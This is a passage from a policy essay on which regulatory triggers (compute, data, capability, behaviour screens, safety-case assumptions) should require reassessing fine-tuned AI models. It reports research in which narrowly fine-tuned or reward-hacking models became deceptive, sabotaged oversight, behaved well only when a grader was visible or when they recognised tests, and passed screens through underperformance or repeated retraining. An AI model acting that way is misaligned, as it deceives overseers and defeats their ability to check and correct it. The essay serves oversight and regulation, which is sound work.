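This objection weakens the claim that fine-tuning makes a model "evil", but it supports the argument about compute less than it seems to. The researchers asked the same questions before and after fine-tuning, and the control models trained on correct answers stayed aligned, so the model's behaviour certainly changed. They also checked samples by hand and did not count answers that only expressed a wish for more power as misaligned. Anthropic's 2026 experiment measured actions, though in simulations.

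Narrow questions can also miss a change in alignment. Wang and colleagues trained one model to cheat on real coding problems. It scored 0 percent on the 44 questions but had become more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. Anthropic's cheating model likewise appeared aligned whenever there was no visible grader to satisfy. Qi and colleagues found no sign of self-preservation or sabotaged research, and warn that ordinary behavioural tests would hardly reveal that the model is misaligned. The published rates may therefore be too low for some kinds of misalignment as well as too high for others.

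The rates vary a lot. Insecure code had a weaker effect than bad advice. A rate of 1 percent can look negligible in an experiment, but it would mean 10,000 bad conversations a day in a product that handles a million.

A more serious objection is that the researchers deliberately wrote thousands of bad answers to train on, which few companies would do. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on natural text by human writers, broad misalignment appeared only if the model also became slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned to begin with. These results don't show that most small fine-tuning jobs make a model dangerous, and large effects are probably uncommon for ordinary companies with ordinary documents.

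The objection is weaker against the experiments on reward hacking, which used real training environments. Google's penalty was a mistake in an actual training run. A company could also, without meaning harm, end up with a dataset in which a quarter of the health advice is subtly wrong.

The main fine-tuning experiments are also dated. They used GPT-4o, o3-mini and open models of the same period, all far behind the best models of late 2026. Developers may have made newer models more resistant, so 6,000 bad answers might not have the same effect on them. There are some reasons to expect that the problem persists. In the low-harm reward hacking experiment, bad habits spread more in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. Anthropic's cheating model and Google's penalty incident both date from the second half of 2026, but they concern reinforcement learning by the original developer, so they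 are weak evidence about light fine-tuning by someone else.

### Missed changes and false alarms

A trigger based on compute can fail by missing a change that matters or by imposing duties after a change that doesn't. The experiments establish the first failure for alignment. A modification that uses less than a millionth of the original compute can change a model's conduct on unrelated subjects, and researchers have shown this with proper controls, in several models and with more than one training method.

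Lowering a compute threshold would not separate harmful fine-tuning from harmless fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 26 datasets of about the same size. The 17 that contained wrong answers or insecure code produced misalignment, while the nine that contained correct answers or secure code did not. A threshold above the compute used in these runs would miss all 17 harmful datasets, and one below it would also cover the nine harmless ones. Harmless jobs would make up a far larger share in real use. A threshold low enough to cover the insecure-code experiment would also cover nearly every firm that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand of its own emails.

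The experiments do not establish that compute and alignment are unrelated. The researchers picked their datasets to produce an effect, so the results cannot show what happens in a typical modification. Very large modifications may well change a model's tendencies more often than small ones, since more can go wrong. Finding out would require running the same tests on a broad sample of real modifications of different sizes.

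There is also no good evidence yet that the one-third rule produces false alarms. Such evidence would be several models that were retrained with more than a third of their original training compute and kept much the same tendencies. Even these would be false alarms only about alignment, because that much training has probably changed the models' abilities, and the Commission chose the threshold mainly to detect such changes.

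## Which triggers could catch alignment-relevant change

A law or internal policy on modified models needs a trigger, the fact that obliges a company to assess a model again. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) looks for triggers that track risk, are easy to measure, are hard to game and don't cover too many harmless cases. It compares fifteen, all of which have drawbacks.

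### Compute, data and type of modification

A compute trigger is easy to apply, and outsiders can check it. But it misses small fine-tuning jobs that change a model's behavior, and modifiers can plan their training to stay below the threshold.

The amount of training data is about as easy to count as compute. In ordinary training it rises with compute, so a data threshold misses the same small training runs as a compute threshold. If the rule counts distinct examples, a company can stay under the threshold by training on a few examples many times.

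A regulator could learn more from the content of the data. Williams and colleagues consider a trigger for fine-tuning on material about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but doubt that anyone could separate it cleanly from ordinary biology. Harmful data can also look innocent. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) had an AI agent audit 13 fine-tuned versions of OpenAI models, 20 times each. Eight came from deliberately harmful fine-tuning jobs whose training data passed content checks, and five came from benign jobs. With access only to the training data, the agent detected 23.1 percent of the harmful cases at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

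A rule can also list types of modification. Hacker and Holweg (2025), in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, class new system prompts, retrieval from ordinary documents and minor fine-tuning as generally insubstantial, and large-scale retraining and reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback as substantial. They treat a distilled model as a new one. Such a list takes almost no effort to apply because the modifier knows which method it used. However, the method is a poor guide to the effect, since reinforcement learning can make a model more honest or less honest. Lists also go out of date, and a modifier can describe its work as a less substantial type of modification.

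Lists work better for exemptions. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden et al., 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists changes that cannot substantially alter behaviour, such as storing the weights in another file format or running the model on different chips with the same output. A rule could safely exempt these.

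Hacker and Holweg would add "consequence scanning", in which the modifier thinks through whom the change could harm. A company would become a provider if it used more than a third of the original compute or if the scan revealed major risks. The scan would catch a firm that trains a chatbot on hate speech, but it would probably miss one that trains on health advice without noticing that a quarter of it is subtly wrong, because the plan wouldn't look dangerous.

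### Measured change in capability

Pacchiardi and colleagues would compare the original and modified models directly. Their preferred method gives each model a level in several broad abilities and adds up the differences:

d = |difference in ability 1| + |difference in ability 2| + ...

Suppose the original scores 3, 4, 3 and 4 on four abilities and the modified model scores 3, 4.5, 3 and 5. The distance between them is 0 + 0.5 + 0 + 1 = 1.5. If the distance exceeds a set limit, the modified model counts as new, or at least meets one of the conditions for being new. The study leaves the limit to policymakers.

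Anyone with access to both models can run the tests, and many developers already run similar benchmarks. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect the work to be "moderately burdensome". A developer that wants to hide an improvement could train the model to do badly on the tests.

This trigger would miss most alignment-relevant changes. The four abilities described in *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* are attention, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning, none of which measures conduct. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge the gap and suggest adding a profile of tendencies, but leave this for future work.

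### Measured change in behaviour

The same study describes a finer measure, which compares the two models' answers question by question. It corrects for the agreement that two unrelated models would reach by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose both versions answer 80 percent of a set of four-option questions correctly. By chance, they would both be right 64 percent of the time and make the same mistake about 1.3 percent of the time, so chance agreement is about 65.3 percent. If they actually agree on 90 percent of the questions, their similarity is (0.90 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.71. The measure shows that some answers have changed even though the overall scores are identical.

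The result of a test-based trigger depends heavily on the questions. Exam questions mainly measure knowledge, so a trigger meant to catch changes in alignment would need tests of how the model behaves, which take more time and skill than marking multiple-choice answers.

Even well-chosen questions can miss a change that appears only under certain conditions. In the auditing experiment by Egler and colleagues, an agent that could only run a standard set of 330 harmful requests detected 19.4 percent of the harmful fine-tunes, again with a 1 percent false alarm rate. An agent that could also read the training data, question both versions and adapt its tests to what it found detected 56.2 percent.

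These rates are rough. With 100 audits of benign models, a 1 percent false-alarm rate means one false alarm. When the researchers allowed none, the best agent's detection rate fell to 6.2 percent. The harmful jobs were designed to escape detection, so accidental changes may be easier to find. Some of the benign jobs had also slightly weakened the model's safeguards, so it is hard to tell which alarms were false.

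### Assumptions, dates and advance plans

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Williams and colleagues suggest a trigger that applies when a modified model no longer meets the conditions under which its developer made the safety case. Like aviation's test of assumptions, this trigger can catch a change that involves no training, such as giving email access to a model whose safety case relies on it having none.

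A concrete assumption in a safety case takes minutes to check, but writing a good safety case takes expert work. A modifier can only check assumptions that the original developer has shared. The trigger misses assumptions that nobody wrote down, and a company can weaken it by writing vague ones. For example, "a person approves every payment" is hard to evade, but a company could claim that "appropriate oversight is in place" after almost any change.

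*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that merging several adapters may invalidate the conditions under which each was tested. A company could therefore have a safety case for every adapter but not for the model that combines them.

Elapsed time is the simplest trigger. Anyone can check the date, and companies can plan for the cost, though they will sometimes pay for an assessment when nothing has changed. It misses changes made between assessments, including a risky update released the day after one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer for promising new tests before major updates without giving a frequency. It recommends setting the frequency by both a fixed period and the change in effective compute.

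An advance plan of permitted changes, like those US medical-device manufacturers use, requires most of the work at the start. The company can game the plan by drafting it broadly, and its tests may miss unexpected side effects.

For AI models, an advance plan can't rely on predicting what training will do. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that reliably limits how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model, and they doubt one will appear soon. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that no amount of questioning a model before an update can guarantee how it will behave afterwards.

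Two networks can give identical answers and still respond differently to the same training. Similarly, 2 × 3 and 1 × 6 both equal 6, but adding 1 to the first number in each gives 9 and 12. Bakman and colleagues built language models that passed standard tests of privacy, safety and honesty, then became badly misaligned after a single training step on harmless data. Because they trained the models to do this, the result shows that it can happen but not how often it does. A sound plan would therefore set limits that each new version must meet in tests after the change.

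### The testing problem and a two-stage answer

A basic difficulty with a behavioural trigger is that the company must test the model to learn whether testing is required. The trigger saves no work if finding out takes a full assessment. But if the company waits for a sign that something has changed, it may never test the model at all.

Companies can solve most of this problem by running a quick, fixed screen after every change and a full assessment only if the model fails the screen. *A Practical SAFE-AI Framework for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (2025) offers a limited version of this approach to small medical AI companies. It tells them to treat every modification as a new version but to rerun only the original measurements, not the whole evaluation.

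The screen should include questions on subjects that the training did not cover, since a narrow fine-tune can change how a model behaves on other subjects. It should also test the model with the instructions, memory and tools that customers will get. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends testing this whole configuration, because memory and tools can change behaviour while the weights stay the same. A developer that offers fine-tuning through an API could run the screen automatically for every customer.

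Suppose a company makes 100 updates, 10 of which change the model's conduct in a way that matters. A screen takes one working day and a full assessment takes 20. The table compares three screens with fully assessing every update, under the optimistic assumption that a full assessment finds every harmful change.

| Policy | Harmful updates caught | Harmful updates missed | False alarms | Full assessments | Working days |
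|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full assessment every time | 10 | 0 | Not applicable | 100 | 2,000 |
| Sensitive screen (90% detection, 30% false alarms) | 9 | 1 | 27 | 36 | 820 |
| Moderate screen (80% detection, 10% false alarms) | 8 | 2 | 9 | 17 | 440 |
| Weak screen (20% detection, 1% false alarms) | 2 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 160 |

The moderate screen catches eight of the ten harmful updates with 22 percent of the work. The sensitive screen catches one more but takes 380 more days, which may be worthwhile for a model that controls money or machinery but not for one that suggests recipes. The weak screen misses eight of the ten, which is the only reason it looks efficient. Its rates are roughly those that Egler and colleagues measured for the standard set of harmful requests.

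Harmful updates may be much rarer than one in ten. If only one of the 100 updates were harmful, the moderate screen would raise about ten false alarms and probably catch the real case. Staff who see so many false alarms will be tempted to raise the limit until the alarms stop.

A rule should therefore require evidence of how many harmful updates the screen misses, as well as how often it raises an alarm. Spot checks would be a slow way to get this evidence, because fully assessing ten of the 83 updates that passed the moderate screen would take the company 200 days and have only a 23 percent chance of including at least one of the two harmful ones. The company would learn more by running the screen on models it had altered in known ways, as Egler and colleagues did with their auditor.

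### When a model or its developer learns the test

Models may recognise a test and behave better during it than they otherwise would. This is a particular problem when comparing versions, because an update could make a model better at recognising tests without improving its conduct, and the screen would wrongly show progress. Testers can partly address this by changing the questions often, building tasks from real use where privacy rules allow it, and checking whether conduct in the tests matches conduct in the product.

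Developers could also get a harmful version past a screen through repeated attempts. Suppose a company retrains after every failed screen and releases the first version that passes. If each harmful version has a 20 percent chance of passing, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five passes is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 percent. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* therefore recommends evaluating a new version independently of the scores that the developer used to select it. A rule could also require a full assessment after the first failed screen, even if a later attempt passes.

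### Small changes and the right comparison

A company should compare each update with both the previous version and the last fully assessed version. The second comparison catches small changes that add up, as it does for medical devices. Only a full assessment should create a new reference version. The periodic check that Schnurr proposes for high-risk systems would also catch accumulated changes.

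The longer comparison is also more reliable. Suppose the assessed version hides its mistakes in 2 percent of test tasks, and each monthly update adds half a percentage point. With 1,000 test tasks per version, chance can produce a difference of about 1.3 points at these rates, so one month's change is too small to detect. After five months, the total change of 2.5 points is large enough to detect clearly.

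Comparing a model with its previous version is still useful because it reveals sudden reversals. If the rate of hidden mistakes fell from 2 percent in the assessed version to 0.5 percent in the previous version, then jumped to 3.5 percent in the current one, the current model would differ from the assessed version by only 1.5 percentage points but from the previous version by 3.

### Five modifications

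The next table applies the eight triggers to five hypothetical changes. The first four start from the model used in earlier examples, which has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens.

- **Domain fine-tune:** a law firm trains the model on 100 million tokens of contracts, and its conduct does not change.
- **Narrow fine-tune:** a company trains it on 6,000 pieces of subtly wrong health advice, and it starts to behave badly on many subjects.
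- **Long reinforcement-learning run:** the model generates 25 trillion tokens of attempts and trains on the best tenth.
- **Distilled copy:** the model trains on 10 billion tokens of a much larger model's answers.
- **New tools:** a company gives an assessed model email and payment access without any training.

| Trigger | Domain fine-tune | Narrow fine-tune | Long reinforcement-learning run | Distilled copy | New tools |
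|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute (one third) | No | No | Only if the generated attempts count | No | No |
| Data (one third) | No | No | Only if the generated attempts count | No | No |
| Type, as Hacker and Holweg class it | No | Only if someone notices the bad data | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Capability | Probably not | Probably not | Probably | Probably | Only if tested with the tools |
| Behaviour | No, barring a false alarm | Yes, if the tests cover other subjects | If conduct changed | If conduct changed | Only if tested with the tools |
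| Failed assumption | Probably not | If the case relies on conduct and someone checks it | Probably | Probably | Yes, if the case assumed no such access |
| Elapsed time | At the next date | At the next date | At the next date | At the next date | At the next date |
| Advance plan | No, if planned and within limits | If the plan tests conduct | Yes, unless planned | Yes, unless planned | Yes, unless planned |

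Conduct tests are the most dependable way to catch the narrow fine-tune, though a safety case or an advance plan can require them. The new tools are hard to catch by testing the model alone, because the model itself has not changed. A conduct screen combined with a check of assumptions would probably catch the last four changes if they were harmful, without flagging the law firm.

### Who should have the duty

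Williams and colleagues describe three broad options. A government can directly regulate those who modify models, which lets it act against a dangerous change but brings thousands of companies under the law. It can instead make original developers guard against risky modifications, for example by monitoring fine-tuning through an API. That keeps the number of regulated companies small, but works poorly for open models and may lead developers to forbid useful changes. Or it can rely on voluntary guidance and liability law, which cost less but may not prevent harm.

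They recommend guidance now, and duties for original developers whenever a government regulates those developers' models. They would add duties for modifiers only if harm from modified models persists, and they sketch how such a rule could work:

1. Does the law already cover the original model? If not, the modifier has no duties.
2. Has the modifier knowingly and significantly altered the safeguards? If so, it has duties.
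3. If not, does it have other reasons to believe that the change could have created unacceptable risks? If so, it also has duties.

Modifiers with duties would register and show either that the risk remains acceptable or that they have dealt with it. Reasons for concern include a warning from the original developer, much better performance on dangerous tasks, and heavy use of compute. Williams and colleagues suggest initially setting the level for heavy use at 10 percent of the compute threshold that brings original models under the law. If that threshold is 10^25 FLOP, the level for heavy use is 10^24 FLOP. The one-third rule allows a hundred times as much compute for modifying a model originally trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

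This proposal handles deliberate removal of safeguards well but is weaker on accidental change. The company with the bad health advice did not knowingly alter any safeguard and has no reason to suspect a problem until it tests for one. Requiring a cheap screen would fill that gap, because a failed screen is a reason to believe the risk has changed.

### Compute as a first filter

The strongest case for keeping compute is as a way to decide which original models the law covers, as Heim and Koessler propose, because a developer can estimate it before any testing. Anyone modifying those models would then screen every change that is not on the exempt list. A full assessment would be required if a change failed the screen, an assumption failed or a fixed period ended. Using more than a third of the original compute could also require one automatically, though changes that used less could still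 need one for the other reasons.

Regulators could also test whether a third is the right level. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose applying each common method of modification to several models in varying amounts and measuring how much the models change. If compute predicts the change, regulators can use the results to set the threshold. These tests would measure capabilities, so a regulator concerned with alignment would have to add tests of behavior.

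### The objection from small developers

Small developers can fairly object that broader triggers would cost them far more, relative to their size, than they would cost a large laboratory. Williams and colleagues report that by late 2023 more than 18,000 organisations were using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which allows fine-tuning. If each modified one model a year and spent 20 working days on a full assessment, the assessments would require more than 1,600 full-time specialists. There may not be that many qualified people. Some firms would stop modifying models, and others would ignore the law.

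A one-day screen for the same organisations would take about 80 people's time, and less if it ran automatically. The original developer is best placed to supply the screen, since it knows the model and can spread the cost over all its customers. The guidance that Williams and colleagues propose for original developers already includes providing or recommending tests.

Hacker and Holweg suggest a lighter route for small firms, based on consequence scanning, codes of practice and documentation templates, with the firms still liable for harm under the ordinary rules. This is a reasonable way to reduce paperwork, but it shouldn't replace the screen. A firm can use a template to record that it considered the risk of dishonest answers, but it still has to ask the modified model some questions to find out whether the model gives them.
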